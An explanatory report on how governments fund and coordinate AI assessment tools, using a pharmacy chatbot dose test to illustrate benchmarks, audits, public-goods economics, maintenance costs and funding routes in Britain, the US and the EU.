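# Public funding for AI assessment tools, and how their many builders can coordinate

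## What AI assessment tools are and who builds them

An AI assessment tool is software, a set of test data or a written procedure for measuring how an AI system behaves or how risky it is. Hospitals, regulators and AI companies use these tools to decide whether a system is safe enough to buy or release. Governments fund part of the development, both in their own institutes and through grants and contracts to universities, laboratories and non-profit organisations. Many groups now build tools for similar purposes, so governments also have to consider how to coordinate them. Otherwise they may pay twice for the same test, or end up with two tests that contradict each other.

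### One test, from question to decision

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to put a chatbot on its website, and a manager needs to know whether its advice on medicine doses is safe. The manager first needs test items, which are questions with a note of what a good answer must contain. One item might read: "I took two 500 mg paracetamol tablets three hours ago and my head still hurts. Can I take two more?" A pharmacist notes that the customer should wait until at least four hours have passed and take no more than eight tablets in 24 hours. In a harder item, the customer has also taken a cold remedy without knowing that it contains paracetamol too.

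A benchmark is a fixed set of such items with a scoring rule, so a buyer can compare systems on the same questions. Researchers have already built some that are close to the pharmacy's needs. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) introduced DoseBench, a benchmark of questions about doses of over-the-counter medicines. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) contains 2,443 cases about prescribing. In each case, the model receives an instruction suited to a hospital department, a simulated consultation with a patient, and three medicines to choose from. Some cases involve a contraindication, meaning a condition that makes a drug unsafe for that patient, and the rest involve conflicts between drugs.

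An evaluation framework is software that sends test items to a model, collects its answers and scores them, so the tester doesn't have to type 2,443 cases into a chat window. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, offers a free framework called Inspect. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it. The tester still has to choose which version of the chatbot to test, what standing instructions it receives, whether it may look things up, and how many times to ask each question. The pharmacy should test the chatbot exactly as customers will use it, because the underlying model alone may answer differently from the finished product.

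The next component is the scoring rule. A computer can mark a test with three options and one right answer, but a person or another AI model has to judge free-text advice, and the result depends heavily on the judge's criteria. The physician-led study *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025) put 222 patient questions to four chatbots, collecting 888 answers. The reviewers rated 21.6% of the answers from Anthropic's Claude as problematic but only 5% as unsafe. For Meta's Llama, the figures were 43.2% and 13%. Newer models have long since replaced all four, so these rates don't describe current models. The gap between the two ratings still matters because a buyer could be given either figure for the same set of answers.

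Simple marking can also mislead. On the drug-conflict cases, the best score Zhao and colleagues report for any proprietary model is GPT-4's 30.36%. Random guessing among three options would get about a third right. The researchers interpret the low scores as a sign of weak reasoning about medication safety. They may be right, but a score below chance is also a reason to check the items and the answer key closely.

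The manager then needs a threshold, the score at which the chain will accept the chatbot. Suppose the chain will tolerate unsafe advice in fewer than 1 answer in 100. If the true rate of unsafe answers is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. A chatbot that is unsafe exactly 1% of the time would have about an 11% chance of answering 222 questions with no unsafe answers. The tester needs about 300 questions to bring that chance below 5%. For a threshold of 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000. These figures assume that the questions resemble a random sample of what customers ask, which a set written by experts seldom does.

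The threshold cannot be calculated. It depends on what customers would do without the chatbot (read the leaflet, ring a pharmacist, guess) and on how bad the worst mistakes are. Once it has a score and a threshold, the chain can put the chatbot on its website, reject it, or release it with a restriction, such as sending every question about a child's dose to a human pharmacist. It may also want the test to include a held-out test set, a group of items that the tester keeps secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. Otherwise a later version of the chatbot might score well because it has memorised the answers.

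### From a score to a certificate

All of this is one evaluation in the usual technical sense, a test of an AI model or system that yields a score or a finding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses AI systems or the organisations that run them, and uses "verification" for checking whether a particular claim is true.

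An audit can involve both. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a qualified party working systematically through an organisation's records, technology, conduct and claims, to give others confidence that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. Suppose the chatbot's maker advertises that fewer than 1% of its dose answers are unsafe. An auditor would ask whether the company tested the version it now sells, whether anyone dropped test items that made the result look worse, and what happens when a customer reports a bad answer. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit, which differ in depth. At the lowest, the auditor relies heavily on what the company hands over. At the highest, the auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, though they consider the top two levels out of reach for now. They also warn that an audit's conclusions can become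 misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their systems.

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) uses "AI assurance" as an umbrella term for the tools and techniques for measuring, evaluating and communicating how trustworthy an AI system is. It covers the dose test, the audit and any certificate that follows. Communication is easy to underrate. In focus groups with 35 members of the public for DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), participants did not always want to know how assurance works, and looked for shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a certification mark.

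Certification is a formal statement that a product, person or organisation meets a standard. If a standard for medicine chatbots existed, a certification body could test the pharmacy's chatbot against it and issue a certificate. Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that an assessor is competent. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service does this. People who write about AI policy often fail to distinguish the two terms. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, for instance, suggest that the service could "certify" assurance firms, but "accredit" would be more precise because those firms are themselves assessors. As of November 2024, DSIT found no fully active certification scheme for AI assurance in the UK.

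### The builders

Britain's AISI, which was set up in November 2023 and is part of DSIT, is a good example of a government institute. It tests advanced models before and after release and publishes tools for others to use. In June 2026 it released RealityTest, a benchmark that tests in five languages whether AI systems admit to being AI when a user asks, and made more of its evaluation software public.

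The institute is large for this field. According to DSIT's annual report (2026), it has over 100 technical staff and has tested more than 30 advanced models. DSIT (2025) put the institute's budget at £66 million for 2025/26, then £60 million a year for the following four years, up to 2029/30, to maintain its current operations. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million. Spread evenly over those four years, that would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £90 million.

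Despite its funding, AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite press reports that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days.

National measurement laboratories are much older institutions that maintain a country's reference standards. They specialise in metrology, the science of measurement, which covers units, uncertainty and comparability between laboratories. For the dose test, a metrologist would want an error margin on the score and instructions precise enough for a second laboratory to reproduce it. In the US, the National Institute of Standards and Technology is both a measurement laboratory and the home of a government AI institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI tests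 models before release, as AISI does, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems that the two bodies had found. Britain keeps its AI institute separate from its main measurement laboratory, the National Physical Laboratory. DSIT planned £131 million for the National Measurement System in 2026/27, over twice AISI's allocation, but that money supports measurement of every kind, so the figure is a poor guide to spending on AI.

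Researchers in universities and research institutes mostly produce benchmarks and the papers that describe them. RxSafeBench takes the typical form of a dataset, a method and a table of scores for the models available when it was published. Someone has to update the items as medical guidance and models change, and publishing a paper does not fund that work.

Among non-profit evaluators, METR tests what advanced AI systems can do on their own and reviews developers' safety claims. It reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues, in their paper, count that review among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels. Three of the paper's many authors work at METR, and others work for organisations that would gain from a larger auditing sector, which is a reason for some caution about their enthusiasm for auditing. According to the paper,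 though, most evaluators can currently only send questions to a model and read the replies, as any customer can, and they rely on developers' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding.

Companies sell assurance too. The AI Underwriting Company, for example, has proposed a standard that insurers can use when setting terms for businesses that rely on AI. The size of this commercial sector depends on which firms count as suppliers. DSIT estimated in 2024 that 524 firms in the UK supplied AI assurance, employed about 12,570 people and contributed £1.01 billion to the economy in gross value added. Only 84 of the firms specialised in assurance. The other 440 were 225 AI developers, 182 diversified firms and 33 businesses that assure the AI they use in-house. Much of what the suppliers sell is advice, training and help with internal procedures rather than technical tests.

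These numbers are two years old but still circulate. Cavanaugh and Camilleri link to the same DSIT study when they credit an ecosystem around AISI and the 2023 Bletchley Park summit with 12,500 jobs. The study counted AI developers and consultancies of all sorts, and did not trace their jobs to AISI or the summit. Brundage and colleagues look only at outside assessment of the most advanced AI, and call the ecosystem for that work nascent. The two accounts are compatible because many firms can help a bank write an AI policy but few can examine an unreleased model from a leading laboratory.

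Finally, AI developers build tests for their own systems and report many of the results in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. OpenAI and Anthropic have also run safety assessments on each other's models. Developers know their own systems better than any outsider does, but they also have more reason to want a good result.

### Which tools serve the public interest

A public-interest tool is an assessment tool that its builder makes to inform the public, users or regulators, and not mainly to earn a profit. A government that pays for tools on the public's behalf needs a way to tell which ones qualify. The definition depends on the builder's purpose, which outsiders cannot observe directly, and the dose test becomes harder to classify each time its owner changes.

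In the first case, an AI developer writes the dose questions and publishes them for anyone to use. The company earns its money from chatbots and may have picked questions that its own product handles well. But it does not earn money from the benchmark, and a rival or critic can read every question and run the test on any model. The benchmark can qualify if the licence lets competitors use it and the developer publishes its own scores even when they are poor. If the company releases the questions only when its new model comes top, the benchmark is closer to advertising.

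If a patients' charity held the questions and kept them secret, they could still meet the definition, which doesn't require openness. Secrecy is useful here because it stops developers from training on the questions. The public needs the charity's results and enough detail about its method for experts to criticise it. A charity that showed its findings only to paying developers would not meet the definition, whatever its legal status. Secret questions do fit awkwardly with the usual economic case for public funding, which concerns goods that it is hard to stop anyone from using.

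The hardest case is a non-profit that the chatbot's maker pays to do an audit. Non-profit status matters little here, because the organisation may depend on such fees as heavily as a commercial firm does. An audit is a service, so the tool is the written procedure that the auditor follows. If the auditor publishes that procedure for others to use, it can be a public-interest tool even when a company pays for a particular audit. The audit report has to be judged separately. It is a private service if it goes only to the company's board, but it also informs the public if the auditor may publish it with trade secrets removed and unwelcome findings left in. Even then, the auditor has to worry about whether the client will hire it again.

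## Why the market may build too few of these tools

A charity that publishes a medicine-dose test lets every pharmacy, regulator and journalist use it for free, but it still has to pay the pharmacists who wrote the questions. Economists call this a public good: one person can use it without leaving less for others, and its owner cannot easily exclude people who do not pay. They expect markets to supply too few public goods. Many organisations benefit from a good test whether or not they pay for it, so each has a reason to wait for somebody else to fund it. If they all wait, nobody builds the test, or somebody builds it once and nobody keeps it up to date.

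### A £2 million test with 100 users

Suppose a good dose test costs £2 million to build, and 100 pharmacy chains, hospitals and regulators would each gain £50,000 from having it. The total benefit is £5 million, so the test is worth building. But a user who paid for it alone would spend £2 million to gain £50,000. If all 100 split the cost, each would pay £20,000 and come out £30,000 ahead, but each would gain more by letting the other 99 cover the cost.

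A smaller group could pay instead. With 60 members, each pays about £33,000, but any member can leave knowing that the other 59 still have reason to go ahead. Members can keep leaving until about 40 remain, when each gains almost nothing after paying close to £50,000. The users could avoid this by signing pledges that bind only if enough others sign. Such pledges are easier to arrange among 100 similar organisations that know each other than among thousands with different needs.

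Non-payers do use these tools in practice, as AI safety non-profits abroad do with AISI's taxpayer-funded software, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

In *The Benchmark Ceiling*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model a private builder that captures only a share, α, of the value that a valid benchmark creates for society. The builder stops spending when another pound would earn it less than a pound, even though that pound might still be worth several to society. In the example, a builder that captures less than 40% of the £5 million would not build the test at all. Where a builder can choose how much to spend, the shortfall depends on how quickly the benefits of extra spending diminish. If benefits rise with the square root of spending, a builder that captures half the value will spend only a quarter of the ideal amount. The model therefore implies that builders will spend too little, but it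 does not show how much too little. Esposito and Zhang do not estimate α, which they list as an open question.

The example also assumes that users know what the test is worth to them, and many may not. In DSIT's 2024 survey of 1,347 business leaders, 98% were familiar with risk assessments but only 35% with red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. A company that has never heard of a kind of test won't pay for it, even if the seller can stop non-payers from using it. This also leads to too few tools, but explaining the test to buyers may be a cheaper remedy than funding it.

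Direct evidence of a shortage is weaker than the theoretical case for one. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked for public comments on AI accountability, and its *Fund and Facilitate Growth Of The Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) lists complaints about too few skilled staff and too little data, computing power and funding. The agency favoured more federal support for independent auditing. However, people who comment on such questions often have a stake in the answer. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) offers more specific evidence. It identifies the lack of standardised evaluation infrastructure as the main limit on what the public can know about Indian models in cybersecurity, vision and scientific research. But a missing test doesn't prove that potential funders are waiting for each other, since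 there may be little demand for it.

### Charging for a secret test

The owner of a held-out test set seems able to avoid the problem by refusing to run it for anyone who doesn't pay. If each of the 100 users values the dose test at £50,000, the owner can charge them each slightly under that amount, which more than covers the £2 million.

Real users, however, would gain different amounts from the test. Suppose 20 large companies would each gain £200,000 and 80 small charities and clinics would each gain £12,500. The total is still £5 million. If the owner charged £12,500, everyone would buy the test, but it would raise only £1.25 million. Charging £200,000 would raise £4 million from the large companies but exclude the other 80 users, although serving them would cost very little. Discounts for charities would help if the owner could tell who needs them.

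A test's results are harder to sell than the test itself. Once the test's owner publishes a chatbot's score, every pharmacy can read it without paying. The owner can recover its costs by showing scores only to subscribers, but then patients and regulators don't see them. A tool meant to inform the public therefore needs another source of funding.

A secret test is also not quite a public good in the other sense, because each use can make it less useful to others. To test a chatbot that runs on a developer's computers, the tester has to send the questions there, and each run gives the developer another chance to record them. Technical protection may reduce this risk. According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined have piloted secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments for evaluation.

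Buyers also can't assume that a secret test is better than a public one. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market with six AI developers, 51 groups of consumers and 13 benchmarks. They measured the gap between a model's score on each benchmark and the satisfaction of the consumers whose needs that benchmark matched best. When they switched from public to secret benchmarks, the gap shrank for most benchmarks but grew for a few. The simulation is meant to generate hypotheses, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real markets.

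### Developers, paid assurance and foundations

A large developer may gain enough from a test to build it alone. If one dangerous answer could cost a chatbot company £3 million in compensation and lost sales, it makes sense for the company to spend £2 million on a test to prevent it, whatever anyone else does. If the company publishes the test, the other users get their £5 million of benefit for free and the government has no reason to step in. If it keeps the test private, they get no benefit, and persuading the company to publish might be much cheaper than paying for a second test.

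The tests that firms run on their own AI may also fail to meet other people's needs. DSIT points out that these firms may tolerate different risks from the people who use their AI, and so spend the wrong amount on assurance tools. Developers have started to involve outside evaluators. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with privileges like those of employees. Anthropic then set up an evaluation practice with the consulting firm Accenture. These arrangements increase the amount of testing, but evaluators still depend on the companies' goodwill.

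Companies also buy assurance voluntarily. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argues that they may do so to protect their reputation, win customers' trust or reassure investors, as Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* reports. These are good reasons to pay for an audit of one's own chatbot, and an auditor can charge for the work because each client needs a report on its own system. But the same client has much less reason to fund a set of questions that all its competitors will use.

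The British government expects the market for assurance to grow a great deal, to more than £18.8 billion by 2035. The figure comes from its 2025 roadmap, and a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament gives the same year. People often confuse this forecast with the one in *Assuring growth*, a think-tank paper (Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024), which used a different method to reach about £18 billion by 2030.

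| Source | UK estimate | Year | What it measures | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSIT, 2024 | £6.53 billion | 2035 | Size of the assurance market | Growth continues at about the rate of the previous five years |
| UK government, 2025 | Over £18.8 billion | 2035 | Gross value added | Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread AI adoption |
| Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, 2024 | £18 billion | 2030 | Annual revenue of UK companies | Britain wins about 8.5% of a $276 billion world market |

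Secondary accounts repeat both dates. ISMS.online, a compliance company's website, gives nearly £19 billion by 2035, which matches the government's document. Greenberg's *AI Assurance Tech Could Bring £18M to UK By 2030* reports the think-tank figure, correctly in billions in the text but in millions in the headline. The two estimates wouldn't be comparable even if the dates matched, because gross value added, unlike revenue, excludes what a company spends on supplies from other companies.

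All three forecasts assume rapid growth. DSIT estimated the market at £1.01 billion in 2024. It would have to grow about 18% a year to reach £6.53 billion by 2035, and about 30% a year to reach £18.8 billion. The $276 billion forecast for the world market comes from the investor Juniper Ventures and starts from $1.6 billion in 2023. It deserves the least weight, because the market would have to more than double every year for seven years.

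The government's higher figure also depends on how fast businesses adopt AI, and official estimates of the gains from adoption have already fallen. In a written answer, UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a minister said that an earlier figure of £400 billion for the economy by 2030 came from a report Google commissioned. The government's own central estimate is now £120 billion, and the minister called the estimates "hugely uncertain".

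Even an accurate forecast would show little about public-interest tools. DSIT's figures exclude non-profits, universities and research organisations because they don't sell commercial services, yet these groups are the most likely to publish tests for others to use. If the market would grow more than sixfold even if many of the present barriers remained, as DSIT suggests, the case for subsidising assurance companies in general looks weak. But those companies will need tests to run, and the 2025 roadmap describes market incentives to invest in new assurance methods as "currently weak".

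Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways instead think companies invest little because they don't know what future regulation will require, which products customers will want, or when demand will arrive. Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026), in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, also find obstacles to both supply and demand. Clear rules could remove much of the uncertainty and let companies sell their services at a profit, but they wouldn't stop users from sharing a published test without paying for it.

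Foundations do pay for work that nobody can easily sell. In September 2026 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation awarded $3.4 million to a team at the University of Virginia (UVA) to study how well benchmark scores predict what people can do in a biology laboratory. The UVA School of Data Science describes the study in *Hewlett Foundation Awards $3.4M to Study AI and Biosecurity Risks*. The team will randomly assign about 150 advanced undergraduates and first-year graduate students to write or correct laboratory protocols with either a leading AI model or only a web search. Without knowing which group wrote them, the company Signature Science will score the protocols and try to carry them out, using harmless organisms and standard cell lines. The team will also test whether it can remove risky knowledge from a model without making the model less useful.

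This is a good use of charitable money, since governments and AI companies rely on such scores and few sellers of benchmarks would pay to find out that the scores mean little. But the trial may give only a rough answer, because with about 75 people in each group and success rates near 50%, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to about 16 percentage points. Testing a single model would show how much that model helps, but the team would need to test several models with different scores to see whether higher scores go with better laboratory work.

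Grants like this weaken the claim that only governments will pay for these tools. Public money is still needed, because a foundation chooses its own subjects and can stop funding the field when its priorities change. A regulator that needs the same test every year can't rely on foundation grants.

### *The Benchmark Ceiling* and the price of expertise

Esposito and Zhang add a reason to expect the shortage to get worse. They treat a benchmark score as a model's true quality plus a consistent bias and some random noise. In their formula, halving the benchmark's validity doubles the typical size of the noise. Validity comes from individual questions, which are most useful when they are about as hard as the best models can manage. A question that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, doesn't help rank them. Questions that have leaked into training data are also less useful.

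As models improve, easy questions stop distinguishing between them and the builder needs harder ones. Few people can write these, because it takes years of professional experience, an understanding of how AI systems fail, and enough skill in test design to produce a question with a defensible answer. Esposito and Zhang therefore expect the price of a useful new question to rise faster and faster as models advance. They argue that ten thousand ordinary annotators can't replace a hundred outstanding experts, because most of the annotators' questions will be too easy.

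Esposito and Zhang use data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation work. The data cover more than 1,000 people in law, medicine, engineering and finance, who on average earned 15 to 25% more per hour on the platform than in their main jobs. Those in the top quarter for task difficulty and scarcity of credentials earned 35 to 50% more, while people doing routine tasks earned almost nothing extra. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, the premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter.

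These figures support the claim that difficult evaluation work costs more than routine work. But they come from a company that supplies such experts, and the underlying wage study is unpublished. The sample may also exaggerate the premium, since a doctor who would earn less on the platform than in a clinic has little reason to join. More importantly, the figures compare hard tasks with easy ones, so they don't show that prices rise as models improve. Esposito and Zhang also don't give the cost of building a benchmark.

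A large organisation could afford to build a benchmark even with the premiums. Suppose a test needs 500 difficult questions, each taking eight hours of expert time at £100 an hour. The experts cost £400,000 at their normal rate and £600,000 with a 50% premium. The extra £200,000 could stop a university group from building the test, but it would be a very small expense for a large developer. The public-good argument depends on who benefits from the experts' work and who pays for it, not on whether experts are expensive.

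The theory also fits some tests better than others. Esposito and Zhang focus mainly on telling the best models apart. But a pharmacy wants to know whether its chatbot gives unsafe advice in fewer than 1 in 100 answers. A test that every chatbot passes can still show this if its questions are realistic and have not leaked. The cost of difficult questions may also fall if AI systems learn to write them and experts only have to check them.

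Esposito and Zhang want governments to fund evaluation as they fund other measurement infrastructure, through permanent institutes like the US National Institute of Standards and Technology or Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL). The institutes would keep their current questions secret but disclose how they choose experts, check for leaks and retire old questions. The law would protect them from the companies whose models they test. Britain took a step in this direction in January 2026, when NPL announced a government-backed Centre for AI Measurement. But AI evaluation would cost more than the comparison with ordinary measurement suggests, because a benchmark can become obsolete as models improve, while a reference weight stays useful when manufacturers build better scales.

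### Building a tool and keeping it current

The dose test would soon go out of date. Medical guidance changes, a manufacturer might launch a cold remedy with an unfamiliar combination of ingredients, and the chatbot's maker might change its interface in a way that breaks the testing software.

*No Last Mile* (Ansari, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) models this kind of decline. It isn't independent support for the case made in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, whose two authors also worked on this paper. In the model, a stock of evaluation methods and other codified knowledge loses a fixed share of its value each period, and new work adds to it. The losses come from changes in technology, in the tasks people bring to AI, and in what organisations count as a good answer. As long as the loss is above zero, the stock will keep needing maintenance.

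If the £2 million dose test lost a quarter of its value each year, it would be worth only about £630,000 after four years without maintenance. If lost value costs as much to replace as it did to create, keeping the test at full value would cost around £500,000 a year, so four years of upkeep would cost as much as the original test. The 25% rate is illustrative, and the real rate will vary. Evaluation software such as Inspect mostly needs programmers to fix faults and support new models, and this work doesn't necessarily get harder as models become more capable. But a benchmark for leading models needs new questions from experts. Models overtook human performance on SuperGLUE, a language benchmark from 2019, in about 18 months, according to research that Esposito and Zhang cite.

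Free riding may be worse for maintenance than for building. A university team gets a publication and some recognition for launching a benchmark, but little credit for correcting one of its questions three years later. To cover £500,000 a year, the 100 users would have to pay £5,000 each, and each could still let the others pay. Meanwhile, companies have strong reasons to spend money on their scores. *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) cites reports that companies spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get top results on the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmark. It also cites an investigation by the news organisation The Markup, which found that many widely used benchmarks were years old and therefore more likely to be in training data.

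A government that pays only to build tools may end up with abandoned tests. Before awarding a grant, it should know who will update the tool, how often, and what happens when the money runs out. Even with money for new questions, a team can't keep its results current without access to new models. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) examined whether evaluators can continue their work, and found no published duration or renewal terms for Kenya's access in an international test of AI agents.

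### Displaced money and wrong choices

Public funding can replace private money instead of adding to it. If a developer was about to build and publish the dose test anyway, a £2 million grant would save the developer £2 million and give the public nothing new. Officials can reduce this risk by choosing tools whose benefits are widely spread, asking what the applicant would do without a grant, and requiring a contribution from other funders. For prizes in assurance technology, Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways suggest that private donors add at least £500,000 to each £1 million prize. Even with such a rule, donors may take the money from another project in the same field.

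Officials may also pay for the wrong tool. They can't observe the £50,000 that each user supposedly gains, and users who expect the government to pay have reason to exaggerate. If the true value is £10,000, the 100 users gain £1 million from a test that cost taxpayers £2 million. A poor tool could also do harm, because a free test with government backing may spread further than a commercial one. DSIT cites a World Privacy Forum review in which more than 38% of AI governance tools mentioned, recommended or included problematic metrics. Some of those tools may only have mentioned a problematic one, but the finding is a good reason to check a method before paying to distribute it.

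The risk of a bad choice is a reason to start small. A government could fund a trial version of the dose test, compare its results with pharmacists' judgements of real conversations, and pay for the full version only if the two agree well enough. It could also ask users to pay a small share of the cost. Some users that value the test would refuse in the hope that others would pay, so a refusal would not necessarily mean a lack of demand. But a £5,000 contribution from a hospital would be better evidence of demand than a favourable survey answer.

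## How governments pay for assessment tools

A government that has decided to pay for the medicine-dose test could give a university team a grant, hire a company, have a public institute build the test, or lend the builders computers and data. The choice affects who decides what the test measures, who owns the questions, and whether anyone will still be updating them in five years. Between them, the United States and the European Union have tried or proposed all the main methods, often several at once.

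### Research grants

With a competitive research grant, a public agency announces a broad subject, such as medical chatbots, and invites proposals. Applicants choose a specific question within that subject and describe what they would build and what it would cost. One team might propose a test of whether chatbots give correct drug doses, and another a test of whether they notice that a patient needs an ambulance. Reviewers rank the proposals, and the agency pays the winners in instalments, typically over a few years. Because applicants choose the question, grants make sense when officials don't yet know what is worth measuring.

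The team usually keeps the copyright, although the agency can insist on an open licence. The team also has to maintain the tool, but the grant ends on a fixed date. Suppose a three-year grant of £3 million covers the £2 million dose test in the first year and £500,000 of upkeep in each of the next two. If the test then loses a quarter of its remaining value each year, it will have lost about 44% two years after the grant ends. The team can apply for another grant, but reviewers looking for new research may not favour a proposal to correct old questions.

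Grant budgets can also change faster than a research team can plan. The National Science Foundation is the largest federal funder of university computer science in the US. For 2027, the Trump administration requested $4.0 billion for it, $4.8 billion less than Congress provided for 2026, according to the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing. Congress may well refuse. It rejected most of the cuts to science agencies that the administration proposed for 2026, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*. But a university that wants to hire someone for five years to maintain a benchmark can't count on Congress rejecting the cuts again.

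Governments can also offer prizes, which pay only for results. In *Ecosystem Requirements* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) suggested bounties and competitions for finding flaws in AI systems. But entrants have to cover their own costs until somebody wins, which small non-profits often can't afford.

### Contracts

A procurement contract suits a government that already knows what it wants. Officials write a specification, invite bids, score them on price and quality, and pay the winner as it delivers the work. The government therefore has much more control over the question than it would with a grant, and it can also require ownership of the result.

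The European Union has used a tender to buy tests for AI risks. Its AI Act makes the AI Office, part of the European Commission, responsible for supervising general-purpose AI models, and the office wanted outside help to assess them. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the tender's value at €9,080,000. The money comes from the EU's Digital Europe Programme, according to BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* (2025).

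The Commission divided the work into six lots, which bidders could win separately. Five of them cover particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats
- offensive hacking
- loss of control over AI
- harmful manipulation
- "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI

An equal split would give each lot about €1.5 million, less than the cost of the imaginary dose test, though the Commission may not have split the money equally.

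The tender notice, the European Commission's *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, describes similar work for all five risks. The contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to model how the harm could occur and to agree on scenarios and thresholds for concern. In a workshop on biological risk, experts might identify the stage of a laboratory project at which novices most often fail, and ask how much chatbot help at that stage would be worrying. The contractor then builds tests for those scenarios. So although the Commission chose the risks, the contractor has considerable influence over which questions the tests address.

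Non-profits won at least part of the work. The research organisation FAR.AI says it will supply the AI Office with threat models, benchmarks and assessments of leading models (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*). Other members of the consortium include SaferAI, GovAI, Nemesys Insights and SecureBio, which works on biological threats (SecureBio, 2026). Technopolis Group, a consultancy, is working on sociotechnical risks (*AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office*, 2026). Larger firms are also involved in similar European work. Woollacott reported in November that a programme led by Capgemini, a multinational consulting company, could result in compulsory technical audits before highly capable models go on the EU market (*Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, 2026).

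The tender was slow by AI standards. BABL AI reported the tender's launch on 17 July 2025, with bids due on 25 August, and SecureBio announced on 3 February 2026 that it had been selected. A small organisation had less than six weeks from that first report to find partners and write a bid, then waited more than five months for work to start. Joining a consortium makes bidding easier, because the leader can handle most of the paperwork and a specialist can contribute only the part it does well.

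The notice describes the new tools as "private to the Commission". This keeps the questions out of training data, but hospitals, journalists and other governments can't download the tools, and outside experts can't check whether the questions are any good. The Commission could allow some outside checking by publishing its methods and a few retired questions. It will also have to pay someone to write new questions, either under the original contract or through another tender.

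A supplier keeps some of the benefit of a contract. SecureBio had already won a contract for biological threat evaluations from CAISI, the US government's AI institute. Even if neither customer lets SecureBio reuse the questions, its staff can apply what they learned on the first contract to the second.

### Core funding for a public institute

Core funding pays for an institute's staff, computers and premises rather than for a single tool. Politicians set the total and the broad priorities, and the institute decides which tests to build. It owns most of what its staff produce and can keep the tools up to date for as long as its budget lasts. A permanent team could update the dose test whenever medical guidance changed, without applying for a new grant. Some governments add a centre to an existing laboratory instead of founding an institute, as Britain did with NPL's Centre for AI Measurement.

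In the United States, CAISI, a centre within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests the most advanced AI models. The statement accompanying the 2026 spending law, as quoted by Federal Budget IQ, provides "no less than $55,000,000" for NIST's AI research and measurement work, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for CAISI. NIST's budget request for 2027 gives slightly higher figures of $56 million and $11 million.

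CAISI has also received a $10 million loan from the government's Technology Modernization Fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The loan brings the centre's 2026 budget to about $15 million, but it was for a narrower purpose and won't recur automatically.

Policymakers in Washington broadly agree that this is too little. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the centre could use more resources, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously backed a bill to give CAISI a permanent basis in law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. The bill would authorise spending, but later spending laws would have to provide the money. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte,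 proposed an amendment with a much larger sum but withdrew it, conceding that nobody could yet say exactly how much the centre needs.

| Amount per year | Who gives the figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | Congress | CAISI's share of the 2026 spending law |
| About $15 million | IFP | 2026 funding, including half of the loan |
| $20 million | House Science Committee | Authorised spending for 2027 to 2032, if the bill passes |
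| $26 million | IFP | A "limited" centre with basic tests and standards |
| $27 million | NIST | The administration's request for 2027 |
| $84 million | IFP | Everything the administration's AI Action Plan assigns to CAISI |
| $100 million | Obernolte | The withdrawn amendment |

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives another official figure for 2027, $28 million. This seems to be CAISI's $11 million plus the whole $17 million increase in NIST's AI budget. According to the House Science Committee's briefing paper, about $0.9 million of that increase is for adjustments to NIST's wider AI budget.

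Some advocates of more funding could benefit from it. In April 2026, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations wrote to Congress asking for more funding for NIST and CAISI (ARI 2026). The signatories include IFP, FAR.AI, two universities and several technology companies, and some of them could win grants or contracts from a larger CAISI. Their reasons may still be good, but IFP's estimate is better evidence than the letter because IFP shows how it was calculated.

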